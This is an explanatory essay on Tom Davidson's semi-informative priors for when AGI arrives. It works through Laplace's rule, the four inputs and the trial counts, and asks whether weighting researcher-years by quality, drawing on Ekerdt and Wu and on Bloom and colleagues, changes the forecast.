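# Researcher headcount or quality-weighted effort: how the choice changes semi-informative priors on when AGI arrives

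## What is a semi-informative prior, and how does it count research effort?

A semi-informative prior is a probability distribution over the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. A forecaster bases it on how much effort people have already put into AGI without success, how much more they are likely to put in, and how long other ambitious research projects have taken, without considering how good current AI systems are. Tom Davidson developed the method for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and his work remains the main example of its kind. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

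In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson frames the problem with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people take as the start of AI research. Once a year she learns the size of the field's inputs, such as the number of researcher-years and the amount of computation, and that nobody has built AGI yet. In 2021, what probability should she give to AGI arriving by some later year?

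The forecast depends on how the forecaster counts research effort. If she measures it in researcher-years, she has to decide whether a year of work by a new doctoral student is as much effort as a year by one of the field's best scientists. Davidson counts them equally.

### Laplace's rule, applied to AI

Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's question of how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of N days so far. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, and updated on the N sunrises. The result is his rule of succession, under which the chance of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same answer the observer would get if she started with two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and then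 took the share of all days, real and imaginary, on which the sun rose.

In the case of AI the thing that keeps happening is failure. From the end of 1956 to the end of 2020, 64 years went by without AGI. The rule then puts the chance of AGI in 2021 at 1/66. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. To get the chance that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 fail, one multiplies 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, and what remains is 65/81. So the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or 20%. (Davidson uses 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had written in 2016 that he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.)

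Davidson thinks the 20% is too high, mainly because of where Laplace's rule starts. Before any trial has taken place, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so a participant at Dartmouth in 1956 who followed it would have expected AGI within a year with probability 50%, and within ten years with probability 91%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and anyone could have known that at the time. The excess optimism carries forward, so a more sensible starting probability also lowers the probability for 2036. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is the record of failure so far, which leaves out the fact that such things usually take a long time. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion post by Davidson, compares the mistake to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand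 for about another month, even though people know how long buildings last.

Another defect is that the rule's output changes with the length of a trial, which should make no difference. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade. With monthly trials, it gives 99%.

### The four inputs

Davidson's repair is to keep Laplace's machinery and open up the choices hidden in it. There are four.

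The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first trial. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson's central value, when a trial is a calendar year, is 1/300, and he thinks anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 is reasonable. He bases this on four groups of comparable cases. The one he trusts most is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because he picked only successes, he adjusts downward to a conservative 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. Two other groups supply upper limits. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he caps the yearly chance at 1/130. Giving every ambitious technology now under development a 1/100 chance per year would also imply more breakthroughs than he expects. The last group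 is notable mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are resolved each year. He considers this group the least relevant to AGI, although it has the best data.

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. They nevertheless carry most of the load. The research organisation Epoch AI makes the same observation in an explainer, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), where the choice of comparable cases "makes a really big difference to the final conclusions". (The explainer also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip: 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 which follows from 1/300.)

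The number of virtual successes sets how fast failures lower the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose the chance starts at 1/100 a year and fifty years of work fail. The yearly chance falls to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with 1, and 1/105 with 10. Davidson considers the first drop too large and the last too small, and uses 1 virtual success for most of his calculations. Using 0.5 instead would lower his central calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

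The start date is the year from which failures count, normally 1956. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, would give a 4.8% probability of AGI by 2036. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work, would give 0.22%. Davidson objects that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one because technology advanced much more slowly, so he weights the years. If he weights them by the growth of technology in France, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 modern years, and the probability rises to 3.1%. So he is willing to weight units of effort by their value when the difference between them is large enough.

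The fourth input is the trial, the unit of effort that might have produced AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is a calendar year.

With one virtual success, the cancellation in Laplace's product works for any first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 1/N amounts to one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, and Davidson's update rule then rearranges into a single line:

probability = future trials / (virtual failures + elapsed trials + future trials)

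Laplace's case has one virtual failure, so the formula gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16), the same 16/81 as before. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means 299 virtual failures and gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, which is Davidson's central figure for calendar years. With this prior, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries learns little from those years. Under Laplace, the same 64 years lowered it from 1/2 to 1/66.

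### Three ways to define a trial

Counting calendar years leaves out how many people are working on AGI, so a year with ten researchers counts the same as a year with a hundred thousand. Davidson tries two other definitions to account for the size of the effort.

In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. To set a first-trial probability, he needs an exchange rate between computation and research, which he takes from an analysis by OpenAI. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI researcher-years had roughly doubled. So he treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute. Because compute was growing very fast and was about to get even cheaper, his central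 estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 15%. Part of that rise comes from giving half the weight to a late start date, on the argument that AGI could hardly have arrived before anyone could afford to run a brain-scale computation.

In the researcher-year version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total of all AI researcher-years so far. This is the version in which the quality of researchers could matter, and it gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate is also 8%, but it combines the calendar-year, researcher-year and compute versions, with starting weights of 30% each, and reserves the remaining 10% for the possibility that nobody can build AGI at all.

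Davidson defines a trial as a percentage increase in total research effort to date, rather than the more obvious unit of one researcher-year, for two reasons. First, if every researcher-year had the same chance of producing AGI and the workforce grew exponentially, the number of trials per year would grow exponentially too, and nearly all the probability would fall within a couple of decades. Davidson does not think anyone in 1956 could have been that sure about the date. The second reason comes from the economics of innovation.

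### Why each 1% counts the same

The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 a simple equation for how research moves technology forward. Write A for the level of technology, here AI technology, and L for the number of researchers at work at a given moment. Then

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where δ is a positive constant and φ describes how past progress affects present work. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, earlier discoveries have used up the easy ideas and the next ones are harder to find.

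The first of two claims Davidson adds is that φ is less than 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L · A^(φ − 1). If φ were 1, this would equal δ · L, and the growth rate would rise in proportion to the number of researchers. But through the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate, which fits only if A^(φ − 1) shrinks as A grows.

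The derivation then takes a few lines. Move the A terms to one side:

(dA/dt) / A^φ = δ · L

Integrate both sides over all time up to the present. On the right, the sum of all the researchers at work in every past year is the cumulative total of researcher-years, R. On the left, because φ is below 1, the integral is A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ). So

A^(1 − φ) = (1 − φ) · δ · R

and taking the root gives

A = k · R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

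where k is a positive constant. If R rises by 1%, A rises by a factor of 1.01^m, and this holds whether R was a thousand researcher-years or a million. With φ at 0.5, for instance, m is 2 and each 1% of additional research raises the level of technology by 2.01%. With φ at −1, m is one half and the same 1% buys about 0.5%. The exact value of φ makes no difference to the definition of a trial. It changes how much technology a 1% increase buys, but the purchase is the same size every time.

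Davidson's other claim is that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of yielding AGI. Since A = k · R^m, each 1% increase in R also has the same chance, and he treats each such increase as one trial. He admits that the claim is not trivial. If equal absolute increases in A had equal chances instead, each successive 1% increase would be more likely to produce AGI than the last, and he sees no sign that striking breakthroughs become more frequent in this way. He also wants his uncertainty about the effort required to span several orders of magnitude, which it does if equal percentage increases have equal chances.

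Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and economists often allow for this by raising L to a power below 1. Davidson leaves the power out of his equation because it would slow AI and the typical research field in the same proportion, and his estimate depends only on how the two compare.

Because each trial is a 1% increase in cumulative research effort, a field growing at a constant rate produces a constant number of trials each year. If the number of researchers has long grown by 11% a year, the cumulative total also grows by 11% a year. That gives ln(1.11)/ln(1.01), or about 10.5, trials a year, which is one trial about every five weeks. Faster growth means more trials per year. A field that stopped growing would still produce trials, but more and more slowly, since each year's work would be a smaller fraction of the cumulative total.

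That steady pace is only possible if some research was done before 1956. If the total had started at zero, the first researcher-year would have been an infinite percentage increase. Davidson avoids this by assuming that the field was already growing steadily at the start date and had a small stock of earlier work.

### From 1/300 a year to 8% by 2036

The first-trial probability of 1/300 applies to a calendar year, so it has to be converted into a probability for a 1% increase in researcher-years. Davidson does this by identifying what he had assumed when he chose 1/300. He had compared AI with ordinary research fields, which grow. If AI research had grown at the ordinary rate, switching from calendar years to researcher-years should not change the forecast.

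So he sets the expected growth rate, the rate at which effort grows in a typical research field, at 4.3% a year. This is the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014, as estimated by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At 4.3%, a year contains ln(1.043)/ln(1.01), or 4.23, increases of 1%. For the two versions to agree in every year, the 299 virtual failures counted in years must become 299 × 4.23, or about 1,265, counted in 1% steps. The first-trial probability per step is then 1/1,266.

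A single step therefore has a tiny chance of success. Doubling all the research done so far takes about 70 steps, and on this calculation the first doubling has roughly a 5% chance of success. Davidson, using an approximation, gives about 6%.

The conversion assumes that a 1% increase in cumulative research is worth about as much in AI as in the typical field. Jones's exponent m may well differ between fields, and the calculation doesn't correct for that.

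The remaining ingredient is the actual growth rate, the yearly growth of effort in AI research. Davidson's preferred figure is 11%, from a count of published papers. At that rate the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 contain 671 trials, all failures, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 contain another 168. The single-line formula then reads

168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%

These trial counts are calculations from Davidson's inputs, and they can be checked against the results he prints for other growth rates.

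| Actual growth rate | Elapsed trials, 1956–2020 | Future trials, 2020–2036 | Formula | Davidson's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 190 | 48 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 4.3% (same as expected) | 271 | 68 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 7% | 435 | 109 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 671 | 168 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 955 | 239 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 1,226 | 307 | 11.0% | 11% |

The figures agree except in the 11% row, which differs by a tenth of a percentage point, and Davidson rounds that result to 8%. The 4.3% row comes from his calendar-year column, so it matches by construction.

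Davidson's companion post explains the same thing more intuitively. It keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300 and defines a trial as the amount a typical field grows in a year, about 4%. A field that grows by 8% then gets through two trials a year, and one that grows by 12% gets through three. The exact figures are 11% for AI research and 4.3% for a typical field, so AI research gets through about 2.5 trials a year. The 64 years of failure become 159 trials and the 16 years to come become 40, and the probability is again 8%.

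Raising the growth rate of research effort from 11% to 21% nearly doubles the number of future trials, but raises the probability of AGI by 2036 only from 8% to 11%. Because the calculation assumes constant growth since 1956, faster growth also means more past failures, and the ratio of future trials to past failures stays at 16 years to 64. However fast the field grows, the probability by 2036 therefore cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, which matches Laplace's figure to within rounding. Faster growth raises the probability by making both sets of trials larger relative to the 1,265 virtual failures, which reduces the effect of the initial scepticism they represent. Similarly, any change in how effort is counted that makes it grow more slowly will remove past failures as well as future trials, so the probability will fall by a smaller proportion than the number of trials.

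The other inputs still matter. With actual growth at 11%, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives a 3.3% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/100 gives 13%. Davidson's range for the researcher-year version runs from 2%, with 1/1000 and 7% growth, to 15%, with 1/100 and 16% growth. The expected growth rate has a similar effect. Davidson concedes that 4.3% may be too low, since a few large, slow-growing fields dominate the national total and smaller ones may grow faster. Doubling it to 8.6% lowers his central estimate from 8% to 5.1%, close to the 4.2% of the calendar-year version. Most of the difference between counting years and counting researchers therefore comes from the gap between actual and expected growth.

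It therefore matters what the two rates measure. Davidson writes that the actual growth rate should be the growth in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality", but he makes no such adjustment. None of the sources he reviewed directly reported growth in the number of researchers, so he used the AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, whose 2019 edition showed peer-reviewed AI papers increasing by 11.4% a year over two decades. In that count, a minor paper by a beginner adds as much as a paper that redirects the whole field. The other rate, 4.3%, is growth in an "effective" number of researchers, which is neither a headcount nor a count of papers.

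## What does it mean to weight a researcher-year by quality?

Weighted effort is the number of researchers multiplied by their average quality:

W = L × q

Weighted effort in a given year, W, is the headcount L times the average quality q, where a reference researcher, such as the median one, has a quality of 1. W also equals the sum of every researcher's individual quality. In the equation from Jones that underlies Davidson's trials, W replaces L, and R becomes a running total of weighted researcher-years.

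The choice of reference researcher does not affect Davidson's trials, because they are percentage increases and a different reference multiplies every year's total by the same number. Changes in q over time do affect them, so if a field doubles its headcount while average quality falls by a quarter, its weighted effort rises by 50% rather than 100%.

Nobody can observe q directly, so a forecaster has to choose a stand-in for it.

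### Four ways to measure quality

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 99 produce the same amount and one produces 20 times as much. If the median researcher's output counts as 1, the field's total output is 119.

The simplest method is to count only an elite, such as the people who publish at the most selective conferences. The example field has a weighted effort of 1 if the bar is ten times the median output, and 100 if the bar is the median. The method needs little data, but the higher bar gives no credit to the other 99 researchers, who produce 83% of the output. The bar also has to be an absolute standard, because an elite defined as the top 1% always grows exactly as fast as the field.

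She can also weight researchers by their publications or citations. Suppose the star writes two papers, each with ten times the citations of a typical paper, while everyone else writes one. A count of papers gives 101 and a count of citations gives 119. Citations capture more of the difference, but they take years to accumulate, and citation habits vary between fields and decades. (If researchers count in proportion to the papers they write, with coauthors sharing the credit, then the paper count that Davidson uses as a proxy for headcount simply is the weighted effort.)

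Pay is another possible weight, since employers have a reason to find out who is good. If the star earns three times the median salary, the weighted effort is 102. It would reach 119 only if her pay matched her output, which university pay scales rarely allow. Pay can also rise without any improvement in researchers' quality, for example when companies compete for scarce staff.

The most ambitious method is to estimate each researcher's ability, meaning how much they would produce given the same time, colleagues and luck. Suppose a statistical model attributes most of the star's lead to a large team, a long career and one lucky paper, and estimates that she would produce five times the median on equal terms. The weighted effort is then 104. This method comes closest to measuring what the forecaster wants to know, but it requires trusting the model.

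| Method | Weight of the star | Weight of each other researcher | Weighted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Elite above ten times the median | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Papers | 2 | 1 | 101 |
| Citations | 20 | 1 | 119 |
| Pay | 3 | 1 | 102 |
| Estimated ability | 5 | 1 | 104 |

Every method except the elite count gives a total within a fifth of the headcount, because one star among a hundred researchers is a small part of the total. The methods would differ more if the field grew without finding more stars. Adding 100 median researchers and no second star would double the headcount, raise the citation-weighted total by 84%, and leave the elite count unchanged.

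### How economists count "effective" researchers

The 4.3% growth rate that Davidson uses for a typical research field comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who measure how much research it takes to keep productivity growing. Instead of counting people, they divide spending on research by the income of a skilled worker:

effective researchers = research spending / average income of a male graduate

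For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues use investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts as the spending figure. Most of this is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. They divide this by the mean personal income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, using GDP per person to extend the income series back to the 1930s. They find that the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since then.

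Dividing by income removes growth in spending that only reflects higher pay. If a laboratory's budget doubles because all its salaries have doubled, it is doing no more research, and its effective number of researchers stays the same. Dividing by income also converts equipment and materials into units of people. A laboratory with 100 researchers paid $100,000 each and $5 million of equipment has a budget of $15 million, so it has 150 effective researchers, the number it could hire if it spent the whole budget on salaries.

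Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure also accounts for differences in talent. Weaker researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to spending and they count for less in the total. This is their first reason for not adjusting separately for diminishing returns to adding researchers.

Whether the argument works depends on the divisor. Suppose pay in the example field matches output exactly, so that 99 researchers earn $100,000 each and the star earns $2 million, for a payroll of $11.9 million. Dividing the payroll by the median salary of $100,000 gives 119, which is the weighted effort. Dividing it by the average salary of $119,000 gives 100, which is the headcount. The star raises the average salary in the same proportion as the payroll, so the adjustment for her talent cancels out.

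Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, make this objection in general form. If pay follows ability, total pay is the price of a unit of ability times the total ability at work, and average pay is the same price times average ability. Dividing total pay by average pay therefore gives only the number of people. Dividing by the price of a fixed amount of ability would give total ability, but nobody can work out that price from average pay without knowing average ability.

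Bloom and colleagues divide by the pay of all male graduates, most of whom are not researchers. Their measure therefore still partly adjusts for talent if researchers have become less able while the average graduate has not. But college attendance has grown enormously, and they concede in a footnote that graduates may have become less able over time. If so, the divisor has risen too slowly, and the number of effective researchers has grown more slowly than their figures suggest. (The footnote refers to overstating a "rise" in research productivity, but it must mean the fall, since productivity falls throughout the paper.) They got similar results when they divided by GDP per person, which does not depend on who goes to college. They say the results are similar partly because the changes they document are so large, so the check supports their broad conclusion better than it supports the exact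 4.3%.

Another check suggests that Bloom and colleagues' effective number of researchers has behaved like a headcount. Since 1960 it has grown about as fast as Ekerdt and Wu's count of US researchers, which uses survey and census data. The match isn't conclusive, because spending on equipment may have grown faster than staff and offset a fall in researcher quality. Still, dividing research spending by a wage adjusts for quality only when pay follows ability and the wage is the price of a fixed amount of ability. Dividing by average pay gives a headcount with an allowance for equipment.

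### Unequal output and unequal talent

Weighting matters little unless researchers differ a lot in quality. Their output, at least, is very unequal. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916, and of physicists in a historical table of their subject. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one. Under this rule, known as Lotka's law, about 61% of authors write one paper, 15% write two and 7% write three. The median author has one paper, and two or three in every hundred have at least 20, so the star in the example would not be exceptional. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, half of all papers come from the 7.5% of authors who write eight or more.

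Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a different rule in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963): half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. That means ten people in a field of 100 authors and a hundred in a field of 10,000, so their share falls from 10% to 1% as the field grows. Under Lotka's law, the authors who write half the papers remain a roughly constant share of the field, so their number grows about as fast as the headcount.

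A forecaster who measures effort as the square root of headcount relies on Price's law, the claim that the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the exact square root. Even if it holds, the remaining authors write the other half, so the forecaster would also need to argue that those papers don't matter.

Neither law distinguishes talent from luck, but *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), by Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues, tries to. It examines the publication records of physicists and other scientists with long careers, and finds that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. It explains this with a model in which a paper's citations are the product of two numbers. One is luck, which varies from paper to paper and follows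 the same distribution for everyone. The other, Q, is specific to the scientist and stays roughly constant throughout her career.

In this model, two scientists with the same Q can have very different records. If one writes 50 papers and the other writes five, the first has more chances at a hit, and her best paper will probably have more citations. A scientist's most cited paper is therefore a poor guide to ability. Q is a better guide, but it would also reflect lasting advantages other than talent, such as a good laboratory.

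Training is one such advantage. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, find that economists with PhDs from the top eight US programmes produce 60–75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than similar graduates of other US programmes. The comparison allows for much of the difference in the students themselves, so the gap seems to come from the programmes.

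Several other things make output more unequal than ability. Someone with a thirty-year career has had more time to publish than an equally good newcomer. A count that gives every coauthor full credit favours people who work in large teams. Credit also tends to go to people who are already famous, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect.

A forecast of AGI depends heavily on how much of the inequality in researchers' results comes from luck. If all of it did, every new researcher would have the same chance of a breakthrough as today's stars had before they made theirs, and headcount would be the right measure however unequal the results. To the extent that ability causes the differences, new researchers who are less able than their predecessors add less than a full researcher-year.

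### Does average ability fall as research expands?

If the most able people go into research first, average quality falls as the number of researchers grows, because the newcomers are less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimate how far this has happened in the United States, where the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. They count as researchers people with at least a bachelor's degree who work in science, engineering or a related occupation and whose main activity is research or development. Only a survey of graduates that began in 1993 records people's main activity, so they use it to estimate the share of researchers in each occupation and apply those shares to census data going back to 1960.

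One way to estimate researchers' quality is to infer ability from pay. In one such model, each person has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, plus separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. People go to college if they benefit from it, and graduates choose the kind of work that suits them better. When a growing sector takes in people who are weaker than those already there, the spread of pay within it should widen. The variance of log earnings did rise, by 0.21 among researchers and by 0.24 among other graduates.

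People who leave research provide a second kind of evidence. They were probably close to the borderline between research and other work, so their pay is a clue to the ability of borderline researchers. In surveys between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that borderline researchers are less able than average ones.

Ekerdt and Wu estimated in 2024 that average researcher ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In the 2026 supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, a paper forthcoming in the American Economic Review, they estimate a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

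Nearly all of the fall comes from the growth of college education. The share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017, so researchers now come from a much larger and less selective pool. The share of graduates who do research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, and this tighter selection slightly offset the effect.

If headcount rose sixfold while average ability fell by 49%, weighted effort rose about threefold, or 2.0% a year over those 57 years instead of 3.2%. With a plain headcount, Ekerdt and Wu get a φ of about −0.8 in Jones's equation. Allowing for the fall in ability makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, which corresponds to a φ of about zero. On this account, ideas seem to be getting harder to find partly because researchers have become less able on average.

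The decline in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate is separate from duplicated work, which gets worse as the number of researchers rises. Average ability depends on the share of the population that goes into research. If the population and its researchers both double, duplication increases but average ability stays the same. The decline would therefore stop once the share levelled off.

Other evidence points the same way:

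- **Test scores.** In two long-running US surveys of young people, those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied aptitude scores in the group that began in 1997 than in the group that began in 1979. Other workers' scores show no such change.
- **Patents.** Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The comparison uses patents from the first ten years of each career and adjusts for the year of the patent. Allowing for technology and number of coauthors only reduces the gap to 42%.
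- **PhD places.** Ekerdt and Wu cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially when a 2002 policy increased enrolment.

The Danish result is the most direct of these because a policy change caused the expansion. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the patent figures cannot fully separate lower ability from less experience, since an inventor enters their data with her first patent. Newer inventors may also have more to learn before they can contribute.

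The most serious objection to the main estimate is that Ekerdt and Wu assume the whole increase in the spread of graduate earnings comes from selection. Earnings could also have become more unequal for other reasons, in which case the model would overstate the fall in ability. They acknowledge the assumption, and the size of the fall is especially sensitive to the figures on earnings spread. As a check, they compare the model with earlier research. Their model implies that the wage advantage of a degree would have been about 32% higher if graduates' average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000, close to the figure of around 30% from a study by Carneiro and Lee. This supports the estimate for graduates in general, though not specifically for researchers.

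The supplement reports the same trends among researchers aged 35 and under. This addresses the concern that rewards for past successes could widen the spread of older researchers' pay without any change in ability. Adjusting pay for sex and ethnicity gives a fall of 52.5%, almost the same as without the adjustment. Immigration makes more difference. In a version that starts in 1970, when consistent data on birthplace begin, the fall is 37.6%, and it shrinks to 31.7% if every difference between immigrants and people born in the US reflects ability. Ekerdt and Wu treat the 31.7% figure as a limiting case, because it would imply that immigrants' average ability as researchers was 85% higher in 2021.

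Their model also assumes that the range of ability in the population has stayed the same since 1960. Better schooling or training could have made researchers more capable at every level, and the estimate would not show it.

It is harder to say what this implies for AI research, because the estimate covers all US research and the effect it measures comes mainly from a slow, economy-wide expansion of higher education. A single field can grow by attracting people from physics, mathematics or software, or from other countries, and they may be as good as the people already in it. Ekerdt and Wu find much weaker selection between research and other graduate work than into college, which suggests that a field can recruit existing graduates without losing much average ability. But AI research has grown far faster than research as a whole, and they don't estimate how selection works when one field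 grows at 11% a year.

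## When does weighting change the number of trials?

Weighting researchers by quality changes the number of trials only if their average quality changes over time. How much researchers differ from one another has no effect. This follows from the definition of a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. If the cumulative total rises from R₁ to R₂, the number of trials is

ln(R₂/R₁) / ln(1.01)

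Suppose average quality has always been q. The weighted totals are then qR₁ and qR₂, and their ratio is

qR₂ / qR₁ = R₂/R₁

The q cancels, so weighted effort gives exactly as many trials as headcount. Davidson uses a continuous version for his calculations, in which the chance of AGI depends on ln(R₂/R₁), and q cancels there too.

In the field of 100 researchers where one star produces 20 times as much as each of the others, a doubling of cumulative headcount from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts as 70 trials. The weighted total also doubles, from 1,190 to 2,380, so it gives 70 trials too. If the star produced 1,000 times as much as each of her colleagues, the weighted total would rise from 10,990 to 21,980, and the number of trials would still be 70.

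In Jones's equation, q multiplies the number of researchers, so it merges with the constant δ. A field of unusually able people reaches a higher level of technology for a given headcount, but each further 1% of research raises that level by the same percentage as in any other field. A forecaster who thinks that AI researchers have always been exceptional, and that AGI should therefore come sooner, would have to raise the first-trial probability, because their ability doesn't affect the trial count.

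If average quality falls by 1% a year while headcount grows by 11%, weighted effort grows by 9.9%, and the field goes through 9.5 trials a year instead of 10.5. Each 1% yearly fall in quality removes about one trial a year, however fast headcount grows.

A one-time fall in average quality removes a limited number of trials. If quality halves and stays there, the field eventually loses 70 trials, the number in one doubling of cumulative effort. The loss is gradual because the work already done keeps its old weight. With headcount growing at 11%, a sudden halving removes 39 trials in the first ten years and 58 in the first twenty. In his footnotes, Davidson describes the same kind of delay for headcount, where the cumulative total takes years to catch up after the number of researchers starts growing faster.

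Average quality can also stay constant when newcomers are weaker than the people already in the field. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades and found that young researchers are less able on average, because abler researchers have longer publishing careers, although each person's work declines in quality with age. A faster-growing field has a larger share of young researchers. If everyone had a thirty-year career, 43% of researchers would be in their first five years in a field growing at 11%, against 26% in a field growing at 4.3%. But those shares hold steady as long as the growth rate does, so a youthful field has the same trial count as any other field with the same growth rate. Only a change in the growth rate would alter the mix of ages, and with it average quality.

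### Three models of recruitment

A forecaster therefore needs to know how weighted effort W grows with headcount L. A convenient form is

W ∝ L^b

where b is the growth exponent. If headcount grows steadily, cumulative weighted effort grows as the same power of cumulative headcount, and the number of trials is b times the headcount number. With b at 0.5, for instance, a field whose headcount grows by 11% a year goes through 5.2 trials a year instead of 10.5.

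The exponent b equals the quality of the newest recruits divided by the average quality of everyone in the field. It is 1 if newcomers are as good as the average and 0.5 if they are half as good, in which case a 10% rise in headcount adds only 5% to weighted effort.

How good newcomers are depends on how the field recruits, which differs across the three models below. The first two models assume that ability follows a Pareto distribution, which is often used to describe very unequal quantities. The share of people with ability above x is x^(−a), where 1 is the lowest ability in the population and a is the Pareto index. A smaller index means more inequality. With an index of 2, one person in 100 has ability above 10, and with an index of 3, one in 1,000 does.

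In the first model, newcomers are a random sample of the population, so weighted effort is roughly headcount times the population's average ability. That average is a/(a − 1), or 2 when the index a is 2. It stays the same as the field grows, so weighted effort grows in proportion to headcount, with a growth exponent of 1.

The exception is an extremely unequal population. With an index of 1 or less, average ability is infinite, and a larger sample keeps turning up people who outweigh everybody before them. The best of L people has an ability of about L^(1/a), the level that one person in L exceeds. When the index is below 1, total ability grows as fast as the best person's, so the growth exponent is 1/a, which is more than 1. With an index of 0.8, doubling the headcount multiplies weighted effort by about 2.4.

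An infinite average is hard to take literally as a description of human ability. But a weaker form of the effect appears with a finite average, because a small field probably has nobody from the very top of the ability distribution. With an index of 1.2, a field that grows from 100 to 10,000 researchers would typically see its total ability rise about 146-fold rather than 100-fold, so total ability grows roughly as headcount to the power 1.08. Under random recruitment, then, if great inequality makes any difference, it makes weighted effort grow faster than headcount.

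The second model assumes that the field recruits from a fixed pool of P people and always takes the ablest person who is left. The person ranked r in the pool has an ability of about

(P/r)^(1/a)

since r people out of P are at or above that level. Adding up the abilities of the first L people gives, for an index above 1,

W ≈ P^(1/a) · L^(1 − 1/a) / (1 − 1/a)

P is constant, so the growth exponent is 1 − 1/a, which is 0.5 for an index of 2 and 0.67 for an index of 3. With an index of 2, the fourth-best person is half as able as the best, and the hundredth is a tenth as able. The top 100 people together have 18.6 times the ability of the best one, and the top 400 have 38.6 times, so four times as many researchers provide about twice the weighted effort.

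This model makes two main assumptions, and both lower the exponent. It first assumes that the field can rank people before hiring them. Ability often becomes clear only after years of work, and able people have other career options, so real recruitment probably falls somewhere between strict ranking and a random draw. The model also assumes that the pool never grows. If the pool grows as fast as the headcount, the field hires the same fraction of it each year and the exponent returns to 1. If the pool grows by 2% a year and the headcount by 11%, weighted effort with an index of 2 grows by 6.4% a year, compared with 5.4% from a fixed pool.

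In the third model, only an elite of fixed size contributes anything that matters, so weighted effort is the same every year and the cumulative total grows linearly rather than exponentially. The growth exponent is 0, but trials continue at a falling rate, as in any field that has stopped growing. If effort had begun in 1956 at its present level, the 65th year would add 1/64 to the total, or about 1.6 trials, and the 129th would add half as many.

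| Recruitment model | Growth exponent | Trials a year when headcount grows by 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, Pareto index 0.8 | 1.25 | 13.1 |
| Random sample, index well above 1 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Best first from a fixed pool, index 3 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Best first from a fixed pool, index 2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Elite of fixed size | 0 | 1.6 in the 65th year, then falling |

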